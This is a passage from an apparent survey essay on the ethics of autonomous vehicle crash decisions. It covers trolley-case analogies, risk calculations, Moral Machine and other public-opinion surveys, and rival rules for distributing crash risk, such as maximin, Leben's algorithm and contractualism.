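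Keeling replies that this makes trolley cases incomplete but not irrelevant. If the difference between killing and letting die matters, it still matters when fault matters too. Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, an essay for the US National Academies, add that anyone can write a case that includes legal liability. That seems right, although each added detail makes it harder to tell which feature of the case people are responding to. Hübner and White think the early trolley literature already helps here. They use Foot's and Thomson's distinctions to separate people involved in a dangerous situation from those who are not, such as someone sitting at a pavement café.

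### Certainty and risk

The third and most serious difference is that the outcomes are known in a trolley case but uncertain on the road. Nyholm and Smids show this with a crash that looks at first like a trolley case. A heavy truck leaves its lane and heads for a self-driving car with five passengers, who will die unless the car swerves onto the pavement, where it will kill an elderly pedestrian. But the car cannot know how much the truck is carrying, or whether its driver will brake half a second before impact. It can only estimate how slippery the road is and how robust the passengers are, and the pedestrian might jump clear. Many people would object to swerving if it were certain to kill the pedestrian, but they might accept it if the chance were 1 per cent. The classic trolley cases give no practice in judging that difference.

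Keeling answers with the standard theory of decisions under risk. On this theory, the software should pick the action a with the highest expected value:

Σ cr(w) · u(a, w)

This has the same form as Goodall's sum, with moral value in place of severity. cr(w) is the probability the software assigns to the world being in state w, and u(a, w) is the moral value of the result if the car does a in that state. Keeling's u can include more than the number of deaths, for example whether the car killed somebody or allowed them to die. There is no point in calculating expected value until u is settled, and Keeling claims that trolley cases help to settle it and that risk only adds the weights cr(w).

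The truck crash can test this reply. Let k be the number of deaths allowed that would be as bad as one death caused. Staying in lane allows five deaths, because the truck is the threat. Swerving gives the pedestrian a chance p of dying, and the car would be the cause. The expected badness of swerving is then kp, and the badness of staying is 5, so the car should swerve when

p < 5/k

| Deaths allowed that equal one death caused (k) | Car should swerve if the pedestrian's chance of dying is |
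|---|---|
| 1 (only the number of deaths matters) | Anything up to 100% |
| 6 | Below 83% |
| 100 | Below 5% |
| No number is enough | Never, unless the chance is zero |

Keeling's reply passes part of the test. With k at 100, the car does not swerve if the pedestrian is certain to die or has a 10 per cent risk of death, but it does swerve if the risk is 1 per cent. The same values fit both the judgement that the car should not swerve when the pedestrian's death is certain and a tolerance for small risks.

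But this calculation requires a value for k. The surgeon case suggests that k is above five, which does not settle whether the car should swerve when the chance of killing someone is 10 per cent, since it should if k is 6 and should not if k is 100. Stories with a hundred or a thousand patients might narrow the range if people answered them consistently. The calculation also assumes that a 1 per cent chance of killing someone is exactly a hundredth as bad as killing them. Some philosophers think that exposing a person to a risk can be wrong in itself, even if nothing happens. A story in which every outcome is certain cannot show how wrong that is, because nobody in it is merely at risk. Himmelreich quotes the legal scholar Barbara Fried, who writes that of the principles to come out of the trolley literature, "none can handle the problem of garden-variety risk".

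Basl and Behrends offer the best reply to the objection, which is to include probabilities in the cases and ask, for example, about a switch that has an 80 per cent chance of working. The objection then applies to the classic cases but not to the method. Philosophers who add probabilities in this way are already doing much of what Goodall wanted.

### Ordinary driving

Goodall proposed risk management as an alternative to trolley cases. The designer weighs the expected harm of each manoeuvre and asks which risks are worth taking and who bears them. This method applies to ordinary lane changes as well as emergencies. Goodall also worried that if the public saw trolley cases as the only ethical problem with self-driving cars, the rest of the field would suffer.

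Himmelreich develops the case for focusing on ordinary driving and gives two reasons why it is harder than it looks. The first is that an engineer has to specify how much a car should slow near a crossing, given the neighbourhood, the time of day and the car behind, whereas a person can follow a rough instruction to slow down. Copying human drivers does not solve this, because studies have found that they yield to pedestrians differently according to age, race and income. The second reason is scale, because a software setting applies at every crossing the cars use, including those hidden by a parked van.

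In Himmelreich's most striking example, a manufacturer that wants to keep its legal exposure constant has a reason to make its cars drive more carefully in rich neighbourhoods than in poor ones. This is because damages for a death in US law depend partly on the income that the victim's dependants have lost. A designer who studied only trolley cases could miss this problem.

Real crashes also support the shift to ordinary driving. Nyholm describes two from 2016, one in which a Google test car collided with a bus and another in which Tesla's Autopilot failed to distinguish a white truck from a bright sky, as well as the crash in Tempe. In none of them did the car have to choose between victims. Nyholm also recounts how the novelist Dorothy Allison responded to stories about who should get a place in a lifeboat. She refused to answer and said the proper question was why nobody had provided more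 lifeboats. For a car, the equivalent precaution is usually to drive more slowly before an emergency arises.

Defenders of trolley cases can accept all of this. Keeling's own definition of the design problem includes everyday traffic, and weighing a pedestrian's danger against a passenger's delay requires some view of what matters morally. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2022) describe regular traffic as a "continuous trolley problem". They argue that self-driving cars always distribute risk among road users, explicitly or implicitly, and that a simple rule such as hitting the brakes does not avoid the question of how to distribute it.

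### Thought experiments and engineering problems

Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, thinks that much of the dispute rests on a misunderstanding of trolley cases, which are more like laboratory experiments than models of a crash. A chemist purifies a sample to isolate one cause, and the rarity of pure samples in nature is no objection to doing so. Similarly, a thought experiment holds everything fixed except one feature to find out whether that feature matters. Answering that question does not solve the engineering problem, which is to design a car that works acceptably in all the situations it will meet, with limited data, time and money.

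Some philosophers have tried to turn trolley cases directly into algorithms. Keeling describes algorithms that take a trolley-style crash as input and return the permissible actions, and he accepts that the objections to them are decisive. They assume that the number of people involved and each person's chance of survival are known. They also need explicit rules, while much of a modern car's behaviour comes from neural networks that learn from examples. Keeling replies that a theory of what makes an action right need not be a procedure to follow while acting. Philosophers can bring such a theory to engineers, and the two groups can work out the design together. One candidate is a principle of Kamm's, on which it may be permissible to turn a threat away from five people and towards one, because that person's death does nothing to save the five. Pushing someone into the threat's path is not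 permissible, because that person's death is then the means of saving the five.

Learning from examples creates a further difficulty, which Basl and Behrends think both sides have missed. Two programmers might agree that the car should save as many lives as possible but disagree about how to train it. One wants half the training examples to show unavoidable crashes, so that the car learns to hit one person instead of five. The other points out that this would leave fewer examples of normal driving and could make the car worse at avoiding crashes. If crash training saved two lives a year but caused ten more deaths, their shared principle would be a reason not to use it. A car trained without it might sometimes hit the larger group, even though its designers had followed the lesson of the trolley case. The argument depends on this trade-off. If a company could train a separate emergency system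 without making normal driving worse, the same principle would favour doing so.

Researchers have also used dilemmas to grade software. In machine learning, a benchmark is a set of test data and a way to score performance on it. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, by Travis LaCroix, describes work that uses dilemmas as benchmarks for ethics and treats answers from surveys such as the Moral Machine as the correct ones. LaCroix calls this a category mistake. Dilemmas are designed to have no correct answer, so agreement with a survey only measures how closely the software matches average opinion. A philosopher can use a dilemma to learn that if people have certain intuitions, a certain distinction may explain them.

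Someone who believes there are no moral facts might reply that average opinion is the best standard available. LaCroix grants this but says researchers often present their scores as measures of how ethical the software is, and a company could use such a score to sell cars. The claim that dilemmas never have right answers seems too strong, since hardly anyone thinks the surgeon may cut up the patient. But a test built from such clear cases would be easy, and a car could pass it and still drive too fast past parked vans.

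### Can designers trust their intuitions?

Keeling and Kamm treat people's reactions to particular cases as evidence about morality. Königs doubts that these reactions deserve so much trust. Most people agree with Thomson that it is wrong to push the large man off the footbridge. Yet the psychologist Joshua Greene found that a majority accept using a switch to drop him through a trapdoor onto the track. The trapdoor hardly seems to make a moral difference. After more than four decades, philosophers have not found a plausible principle that fits all the reactions, and Königs concludes that people are probably reacting to things that do not matter morally.

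If so, trolley cases offer no direct guidance on how cars should crash, but they still bear on how designers should decide. Königs argues that because crashes involving self-driving cars so closely resemble trolley cases, designers should distrust their reactions to particular crashes as well, and should start from more general judgements. For example, he holds that people in cars should not shift their risks onto cyclists and pedestrians, and that killing someone who has run a red light is more permissible than killing someone who has not. His argument also threatens Keeling's, because the case of the skidding motorcyclist counts against harm minimisation only if readers can trust their reaction to it.

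One objection is that trolley cases mislead because they are so simple, and that people would judge realistic crashes better. Königs replies that realistic crashes add risk and other people's reactions, which human judgement handles badly. Another objection is that general principles are themselves summaries of reactions to cases. That may be true of some principles, but the rule against shifting risks onto others is also supported by everyday situations that involve no choice about whom to kill. The researchers at North Carolina State University who hope to train cars on people's moral judgements about traffic would likewise need evidence that those judgements are steadier than judgements about trolleys.

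Unlike Königs, Norbert Paulo argues in *The Trolley Problem in the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) that direct analogies with the bystander and footbridge cases can inform judgements about some car dilemmas. Both think philosophers have dismissed the trolley literature too quickly, but Paulo uses it to reach verdicts, while Königs draws a warning from it.

### Where the two sides agree

The positions have moved closer since 2016. Nyholm, who first examined the analogy sceptically, now thinks that people working on the ethics of self-driving cars should neither rely on it alone nor ignore it. Nyholm argues that even listing the differences between trolley cases and real crashes is useful, because it shows what matters in the crashes. Himmelreich allowed from the start that trolley cases have an important place, and Keeling gave up the crash algorithms. Both sides now accept that the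 main decisions are about risk, that fault and the law bear on those decisions, and that designers should not program a car with a verdict taken from a thought experiment.

Later work has mostly built on this common ground. Adam Henschke and Chirag Arora argue in a 2024 paper, summarised in the University of Twente's *UT philosophers Adam Henschke and Chirag Arora publish new article*, that designers should draw on a range of values and judge both the individual car and the whole system of vehicles. Agreeing on a method does not settle how much weight each value should get, including how many deaths allowed would be as bad as one death caused.

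## Should surveys of public opinion decide how a car behaves?

Philosophers have not settled how much weight a car should give to each value, so some psychologists have asked the public. Their surveys range from a hundred people to more than two million, and they are good evidence of which of two deaths people would choose. Whether a regulator should turn those choices into rules is a separate question, and even the researchers who ran the largest survey do not endorse this without qualification.

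### Cars that sacrifice their passengers

In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) asked whether a car should kill its own passenger to save others. Their six online studies, published in *Science* in 2016, each surveyed between 182 and 451 US residents. In the first study, 76 per cent thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, only 23 per cent approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian. People still leaned towards sacrifice when they imagined a relative in the car with them.

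They were much less keen to own such a car. People who imagined riding with a family member rated how likely they were to buy each car on a scale of 1 to 100. The median was 19 for a car that would sacrifice them both and 50 for a car that would protect them even if it killed 10 or 20 pedestrians.

This is a social dilemma, in which each person does better by making a choice that leaves everyone worse off if all make it. Suppose a car threatens ten pedestrians and could save them by killing its one passenger. Someone who did not know which of the eleven people they would be would have a 10 in 11 chance of dying if the car drove on and 1 in 11 if it swerved, so they would want all cars to swerve. But a buyer's own car mostly affects the buyer's risk as a passenger, so the buyer is safer in a car that protects its passengers, whatever other people buy.

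A law could take the choice away from buyers by requiring cars to sacrifice passengers to save more people, but most participants did not want one. The median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a law and 21 with one. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that regulation might increase deaths by delaying a safer technology. Suppose that self-driving cars would save 10,000 lives a year by crashing less often, and that the law would save another 100. If the law delayed the cars by a year, it would take a century to save as many lives as the delay had lost.

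We can only guess how long any real delay would be. Participants were predicting whether they would buy a car that was not yet on sale, just after imagining it killing them, in some versions with their child beside them. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that the gap reflected opinion on a very new issue and might not last.

### The Moral Machine

The same three researchers then helped to build a much larger survey. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes a website that opened in June 2016 and worked like a game. Visitors saw two pictures of an unavoidable accident, one in which the car stayed on course and one in which it swerved, and clicked on the outcome they preferred. Each outcome killed between one and five characters, drawn from a set of 20 that included children, doctors, criminals and pets.

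The software generates the dilemmas in sessions of 13. One is completely random, and the other twelve test species, number of characters, age, gender, fitness and social status, with two dilemmas for each. In every dilemma, the software also varies whether the characters are passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, and whom the car will kill if it does nothing. About 26 million combinations are possible. Because several features change at once, the researchers could estimate how much weight people gave each one when it competed with others.

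Visitors from 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions. Awad and colleagues measured each preference as a difference between two probabilities. The probability that visitors spared younger characters was 0.49 higher than the probability that they spared older ones, so they chose the young in roughly three cases out of four. Only the preferences for saving humans over pets (0.58) and more lives over fewer (0.51) were stronger. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024) list the rest in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*. Visitors favoured people who were crossing legally and people of higher status (0.35 each), and weakly preferred fit people (0.16), women (0.12), pedestrians over passengers (0.10) and staying on course (0.06).

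Almost half a million visitors also answered questions about themselves. Men and women, rich and poor, and religious and secular visitors differed in how strongly they held these preferences, but no group reversed any of them.

Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues sorted the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents into three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one is mainly Latin America and places with French influence. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026), a study of robots run by language models, scores four countries on a scale from 0, the weakest preference in any of 117 countries, to 1, the strongest.

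| Preference for saving | USA | Mexico | China | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More people | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Younger people | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Higher-status people | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.37 |

Japan's score of zero means that the preference for fewer deaths was weaker there than in any other ranked country, not that Japanese visitors were indifferent to the number of deaths.

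Some of the differences correlate with social conditions. Visitors from countries with greater economic inequality favoured high-status characters more, and visitors from poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of people who crossed illegally. Elaine Herzberg was crossing illegally when the Uber car killed her in Tempe, so a car that copied its country's preferences might protect a pedestrian like her less in a rich country than in a poor one.

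### Adding a third answer

Visitors to the Moral Machine could not say that a car should ignore age or gender. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, added that option. They surveyed 2,352 people in samples that roughly matched the populations of the United States and Britain. Some had to choose which of two groups to kill, and their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's. The rest could also choose to treat both groups equally.

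That third answer did not mention killing, which may have made it more attractive. In a second study, with 843 Americans, Bigman and Gray reworded it so that the car decided whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features.

| Choice | Only two answers | Chose equal treatment, first study | Chose equal treatment, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women or men | 87.7% save women | 97.9% | 92.6% |
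| Young or old | 96.1% save the young | 77.3% | 61.1% |
| More or fewer people | 99.6% save more | 39.7% | 17.9% |

The figures for age and number are the ones Paulo and colleagues take from the study's supplement, and one of them has since been disputed.

In their reply to Bigman and Gray, Awad and his co-authors noted that the rewording had cut support for equal treatment by at least 16 points on half of the questions. They also released data from sliders that visitors could move after each session to show how much each feature should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. The 585,531 people who moved at least one slider still favoured the young, the law-abiding and the larger group. But they put social status at the midpoint, although their earlier choices had favoured high-status characters. This support is weaker than it appears, because each slider started at a position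 that the software had estimated from the visitor's answers. Paulo and colleagues suspect that some people did not want to contradict themselves.

"Equal treatment" can also mean several things. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that people want impartiality, which rules out deciding by personal features but doesn't determine what the car should do instead. If a car is heading for a woman and could swerve into a man at the roadside, staying on course and choosing at random between them are both impartial. An impartial rule can also be terrible in particular cases. A rule against swerving, for example, would kill both a mother and her child even when the car could save one by swerving into the other.

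The researchers asked 102 people about nine dilemmas, each time offering one specific impartial rule as the third answer. Staying on course was the most popular rule at 76 per cent, followed by random choice at 67 per cent and alternating between the two groups at 61 per cent. People chose the impartial answer about 90 per cent of the time in dilemmas about gender, 74 per cent in those about status and only 41 per cent in those about age.

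In the three versions of the question, support for ignoring age was 77, 61 and 41 per cent. The samples differed and the last one was small, but a regulator who relied on a survey to decide whether cars may favour children could get either answer, depending on the survey. Support for ignoring gender stayed at around 90 per cent or higher, so survey results seem most stable on gender, which regulators would find the easiest question even without a survey.

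### Can a preference become a rule?

Later studies answer the sampling objection better than the others. People chose to play the Moral Machine, and Awad and colleagues accept that the visitors do not represent their countries and that policymakers should not treat the data as the final word. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, points out that too few people in African countries took part for a separate African cluster to emerge. But Bigman and Gray reproduced the main results with better samples, so self-selection probably does not explain them, at least in the United States and Britain.

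The certainty in the dilemmas is harder to defend, because visitors knew exactly who everyone was and who would die. Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, writes that current systems cannot reliably detect age, gender or social status, and cannot always count the people in front of them. Engineers therefore cannot program these systems to act on a preference for doctors over homeless people. According to Hölzer, Bonnefon has explained that the team included social status to show the limits of using such experiments to guide policy.

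Even a perfect survey would show only what people prefer, not whether their preferences are right. The philosopher John Harris compares the Moral Machine website to deciding whether the world is flat by asking people which answer they would like, in a passage quoted by Paulo and colleagues in their 2024 chapter. Bigman and Gray similarly argue that if the website had forced visitors to choose between black and white pedestrians, the totals might have revealed a racial bias, but that would not mean that people wanted racist cars on the road.

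LaCroix's worry about grading software by its agreement with surveys also applies to *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026), which scores language models by how far their nine preferences are from the human averages. A model that treated men and women alike would score worse than one that slightly favoured women, but few people would call the first model less ethical.

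Paulo and colleagues agree that majorities can be wrong but think Harris dismisses public opinion too quickly. They argue that philosophers' judgements are not obviously more reliable, citing Schwitzgebel and Cushman, who found no level of expertise that made philosophers less sensitive to the order and wording of cases. Paulo and colleagues would still disregard a majority that voted to sacrifice a minority for dubious reasons. This exception is sensible, but it rests on a moral principle that did not come from the vote, so they concede much of Harris's point.

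### What regulators need to know

Awad and colleagues argue that regulators need to know what the public will accept, because ethicists' agreement would be useless if people refused to buy the cars or share the road with them. They do not propose to settle the matter by a vote. In 2017 a German ethics commission rejected any distinction by age. Awad and colleagues warn that a government that gives children no priority will have to explain why, and will face a backlash when a car sacrifices children in a dilemma, though they do not say the commission was wrong. Bonnefon adds that the commission's experts disagreed on some points, and thinks it unfortunate that citizens had no chance to state their preferences.

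This is a good reason to run surveys, though not necessarily these. Someone worried about a backlash needs to know how people would react to a policy once they had heard the reasons for it, and a choice between two pictures does not measure that. A 2021 study by Julian De Freitas and Mina Cikara comes closer. Participants were outraged by cars that deliberately killed members of one group, even when that group was not the one they favoured, and less outraged by cars that chose at random. A policy of saving children might therefore cause a backlash too. None of these surveys measured how much delay people would accept to make a hidden crossing safer, a question regulators will face much more often.

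### A political question

Himmelreich saw choosing rules for cars as a political problem more than a moral one. Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez, in *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?*, distinguish the two kinds of problem more sharply. A driver whose brakes fail faces a moral question about how to treat other people's interests, while a lawmaker who writes rules for all cars has to ask what the community should do, given its aims and means. On this view, lawmakers should treat people's moral opinions as social facts to take into account, rather than search for the morally correct answer or copy the majority's intuitions. For example, a parliament might give priority to pedestrians because they are more vulnerable and because everyone walks sometimes.

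Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues also want all the cars in a territory to follow the same rules. Buyers then could not choose a car that favours its passengers more than their neighbours' cars do, but they could still refuse to buy a self-driving car. The researchers think surveys can help lawmakers choose how to achieve a community's aims, but they expect more from consensus conferences, in which citizens deliberate with experts about the public good.

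This approach does not remove the moral question entirely. Someone has to find out what the community's aims are, which Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues admit is difficult, and choose the procedure. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) uses Moral Machine data to test ways of reaching collective consent. In its simulated elections, 137 countries vote on 100 possible policies. Each country has one vote, so China has the same say as a country with a thousandth of its population. Anyone who thinks this fair or unfair is making a moral judgement about the procedure.

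In their book *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, which Hölzer reviews, Paulo and Kirchmair argue that the public must decide, through broad debate, whom cars should save. They adapt a method by Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane, in which a policy gains support the more it matches both public preferences and serious moral theories. Researchers first screen the preferences for bias. If the result is unclear, the decision rests on human rights. On age, the surveys conflict, and so do the theories, since a utilitarian might favour the young while a Kantian would forbid the distinction. The car should therefore ignore age, because people have a right to equal treatment.

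That example depends mainly on human rights. Public opinion matters more to their view that a car should save the larger group, for which they cite Bigman and Gray's second study, reporting that 81.6 per cent chose to save more people. Hölzer thinks they misread the supplement and that 81.6 per cent chose equal treatment. Hölzer is probably mistaken, because support for equal treatment on this question was about 40 per cent in the first study, and Bigman and Gray write that the only substantial change in the second concerned people who break the law. A rise from 40 to 82 per cent would have been a much larger change.

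Hölzer's other criticisms are stronger. Paulo and Kirchmair do not explain how much a popular preference should count against a moral theory that opposes it, and they say little about probabilities until their advice to policymakers. Hölzer wants policymakers to use only studies that reflect what cars can detect and predict. Hölzer argues that until cars can reliably estimate the danger of swerving, they should brake in their own lane by default. This is close to the impartial rule that most participants chose in the 2025 study.

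## How should the risk of a crash be divided between people?

Even a car that always brakes in its own lane divides risk between people, because it leaves most of the danger with whoever is in front of it. Steering away moves some of that danger to the passengers or to someone at the roadside. A manoeuvre's risk distribution is the way it divides the chance and severity of harm among the people it affects. Philosophers have proposed several rules for choosing between risk distributions, and these rules often lead to different choices.

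### One emergency, three options

Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of a car with one passenger. The car can brake in its lane (A), brake and steer into a barrier (B), or steer into the barrier a moment later (C). The table gives each person's percentage chance of dying.

| Option | Pedestrian | Passenger | Total | Higher of the two | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
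| B | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 0 |

Minimising total risk favours A. In a thousand emergencies like this one, A would kill about 80 pedestrians and 10 passengers, B would kill 50 of each, and C 60 of each. A utilitarian counts all these deaths equally, so it doesn't matter that eight out of nine deaths under A are pedestrians. The total would be the same if the pedestrian and the passenger swapped risks.

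Maximin chooses the option whose worst-off person fares best. It compares only the highest risk under each option, which is 8, 5 or 6 per cent, so it favours B. B saves 30 pedestrians, but 40 more passengers die. A defender of maximin can say that a pedestrian facing an 8 per cent risk has a fair complaint when a passenger, protected by the car, faces 1 per cent.

An equality rule based only on the gap between the two people ranks B and C equally, although C is worse for both. Anyone who cares about equality therefore also needs a rule that rejects an option when another is better for everybody, which makes B the choice.

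Maximin does not rank C above B, but it does rank C above A, although C would kill 30 more people in a thousand emergencies. Even an option that gave both people a 7.9 per cent risk would rank above A, though it would raise the passenger's risk by 6.9 percentage points to lower the pedestrian's by 0.1. A compromise is to give higher risks extra weight without ignoring the lower ones, for instance by squaring each person's risk before adding. The scores are then 65 for A, 50 for B and 72 for C, so B is best, followed by A and then C. But someone has to choose how much extra weight to give, and raising each risk to the power of 1.3 instead of squaring it would put A narrowly ahead of B.

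Adding up harms also causes trouble when they differ in kind. Kauppinen, in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, imagines a driver who must either risk permanently damaging a cyclist's arm or set off a rock slide that will destroy a thousand parked cars. He thinks the driver should set off the slide, however much the cars are worth. Under his rule, we add up only the harms that are serious enough to be weighed against the gravest one at stake.

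### Leben's algorithm

The philosopher Derek Leben proposed maximin for crashes in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017) as an alternative to the utilitarian solution. Rawls had argued that people behind a "veil of ignorance", who did not know their own position, would choose to make the worst position as good as possible. Leben asks what people would choose if they did not know whether they would be the passenger or a pedestrian.

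The Philosophical Disquisitions blog post *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) summarises the paper and works through the algorithm in a case with one passenger and four pedestrians.

1. List the people, the possible actions, and each person's chance of survival under each action. If the car slows down in its lane, each pedestrian's chance falls from 0.99 to 0.05. If it swerves into a wall, the passenger's chance falls from 0.99 to 0.01.
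2. Find the lowest chance of survival under each action. These are 0.05 for slowing down and 0.01 for swerving.
3. Choose the action for which that lowest chance is highest. Here the car slows down.
4. If two actions tie, set the tied values aside and compare the next lowest. If nothing separates them in the end, choose at random.

With these figures, slowing down would kill 3.8 people on average and swerving would kill 1.0. If the pedestrians had the 0.01 chance and the passenger the 0.05, the car would swerve. The choice depends on a difference of four percentage points, not on the number of people in the road.

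Leben accepts that this looks wrong to many people. He replies that it looks less wrong to someone who takes the veil seriously, and that any moral rule produces strange results if a machine follows it consistently. That is probably true, but some results are stranger than others, and nearly three extra deaths is a lot to accept.

Leben (2019), in *Ethics for Robots*, also defends his approach against the complaint that it penalises motorcyclists who wear helmets. He calls the worry that it would discourage helmet use silly, since a rider is far more likely to have an ordinary crash than to meet a car choosing between two riders. He also argues that the approach is fair, because the software does not target anyone and any procedure that people would choose behind a veil of ignorance is fair by definition. This second reply assumes a view of fairness that his critics reject.

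Leben would let software use age and size, because they affect a person's chance of surviving, but not race, religion or occupation. Older people are less likely to survive crashes, so maximin would tend to steer cars away from them, whereas most visitors to the Moral Machine wanted to save the young.

The blog post calls the algorithm eminently practicable because accident records could supply the chances of survival. In 2025 Hölzer doubted whether cars can reliably estimate the danger of swerving, and that doubt applies here too. The rules also differ in how accurate the estimates must be. In the three-option case, an error of just over one point in a single figure can reverse the choice between A and B for a car that minimises total risk, while a car that uses maximin would need an error of more than three points.

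### Would people behind the veil choose maximin?

Keeling rejected Leben's answer in 2018, partly because he thought the people behind Leben's veil are choosing between gambles. Rawls had them divide up "primary goods", which are things that anyone wants whatever their plans, such as liberty and income. Survival is plausibly a primary good, but a chance of survival may not be. Keeling therefore argued that the theory of rational choice under risk applies to the choice Leben describes.

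Keeling uses John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's axioms for choices under risk. One of them, continuity, implies that if a person prefers a day at the seaside to a day at home, and a day at home to dying, then they will still prefer the trip to staying home if its chance of death is small enough. Somebody who judged every gamble by its worst outcome would stay at home, because any trip carries some chance of death. Yet people do travel, and they seem rational in doing so.

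In Leben's example, a person with an equal chance of being any of the five people would have a 76 per cent chance of dying if the car slowed down and 21 per cent if it swerved. The economist John Harsanyi argued that people behind a veil would reason this way and choose the best average. Leben objects that Harsanyi's rule allows the happiness of many to outweigh the suffering of one. Rawls defended his rule by arguing that people behind the veil have no grounds for assuming equal chances. His argument is more convincing for the design of a whole society than for a crash, where accident statistics give a fair idea of how often people end up in each position.

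Leben later changed the fourth step. In the 2017 version, the software set aside every value equal to the tied minimum. In the 2019 version, called leximin, it sets aside only one copy of that minimum from each option and compares what is left. Leben explains the change with a choice between payoffs of (1, 2, 2) and (1, 1, 2) for three people, where higher numbers are better. The old rule ended in a coin toss, although the first option is better for one person and worse for nobody. Leximin picks the first option.

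The change also matters when a car must hit either one person or five, all with the same chance of surviving. Under the old rule the car chooses at random, and under the new one it saves the five. Keeling had already noted that leximin favours the larger group in such cases. But group size still matters only when the chances are exactly equal, which will hardly ever happen with software that estimates survival from speed and angle. If the four pedestrians have a 0.05 chance of surviving and the one passenger has a 0.01 chance, the new rule still favours the passenger, and would do so even if there were forty pedestrians.

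Leben expects the principles to agree in most normal driving and to differ in small adjustments that add up over millions of trips. He predicts that utilitarian software would have fewer collisions in total and software using maximin might have fewer fatal ones. He proposes testing these predictions in simulation. Engineers have since written software that applies several of the principles.

### Judging before the crash or after it

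Scanlon's contractualism does not require maximin. Whether anyone could reasonably reject a policy depends on when the policy is assessed. Ex ante contractualism considers the risk each person faces under the policy before anyone knows who will crash, while the ex post version considers the harm people actually suffer.

The ex ante version lets cars keep their speed at a crossing hidden by a parked van, because each pedestrian accepts a tiny risk and many of them also want to travel quickly. The ex post version is too demanding here. Somebody has been badly hurt to save each driver less than a second, so the cars should have slowed down, however slowly they were already going. But the ex ante version can be too permissive, since it can approve a policy that is certain to kill people as long as nobody knows in advance who they will be.

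Applied to options A and B, the ex ante test depends on how people travel. Let q be the share of a person's emergencies in which that person is the pedestrian. Their average risk is 1 + 7q per cent under A and 5 per cent under B, so A is better for them when

q < 4/7

Most people who walk and ride about equally should therefore prefer A, which also minimises total risk. Someone who always walks should prefer B and can object that A adds 3 percentage points to their risk. Someone who always rides can object that B adds 4 points to theirs. The rider has the stronger objection if the size of the increase matters more, but the walker does if the resulting level of risk matters more, because the walker would face an 8 per cent risk under A and the rider only 5 per cent under B. Asking what people could reasonably reject does not settle which comparison to make.

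The distinction also bears on whether to allow self-driving cars at all. Berkey (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, reports wide agreement that the cars will significantly reduce deaths and injuries. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, discuss Lin's concern that this reduction would trade some lives for others. If annual deaths fell from 40,000 to 20,000, some of the 20,000 who died would have lived without the change, and ex post they have a complaint. Ex ante, nobody knows whether they will be among them, and everyone whose own risk falls has a reason to accept the cars. Kauppinen quotes Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin as holding that no benefit to others can justify violating someone's fundamental rights. Anyone who agrees would require the risk to fall for each person, including people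 who travel only on foot, as well as in total.

Hevelke's *Selbstfahrende Autos und Trolley-Probleme* discusses a harder case, in which a crash is unavoidable and the car weighs potential victims against each other. German criminal law judges such a choice from the victim's side. *Coping with Moral Dilemmas in German Criminal Law Theory and Justice* describes a driver who steers a full school bus onto the pavement and kills a pedestrian, because hitting an obstacle would have killed everyone on board. The driver acts unlawfully however many children survive, although the law may excuse someone who would otherwise have had to sacrifice their own life, a pressure that a programmer does not face.

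### Agreement between people who disagree

Leben thinks that moral problems resemble engineering problems, with solutions that do not depend on culture. Brändle and Schmidt (2021), in *Autonomous Driving and Public Reason*, draw on Rawls's later political philosophy instead. Citizens of a free society hold moral views that are reasonable but incompatible. If a state put utilitarian values into every self-driving car, it could not justify this to a Kantian who then felt unable to use one. Brändle and Schmidt therefore want the rules to rest on public reason, which starts from commitments all reasonable citizens share. They do not use the veil of ignorance, partly because nobody has established that citizens accept it.

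Their method begins with finding out, partly through surveys and other research, which commitments people share. The next step is to look for conflicts between them, such as between a right to mobility and the belief that nobody may impose a serious health risk on others. People then revise their general or particular commitments as needed until they reach the most plausible set. Survey results inform the outcome but do not decide it.

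This process would rule out option C, since neither person has any reason to accept it when B is available. Choosing between A and B is harder. Brändle and Schmidt mention two reasons why a car might steer away from a cyclist and accept a higher risk of hitting an object. The cyclist would probably suffer worse injuries, and it seems unfair to put the danger on the cyclist when the person in the car creates it by travelling at speed in a heavy vehicle. Both reasons support B. But Brändle and Schmidt also suggest that a society might agree to have cars keep their course unless turning would significantly reduce the risk to the worst-off person. People would then have to decide whether a reduction from 8 to 5 per cent is significant.

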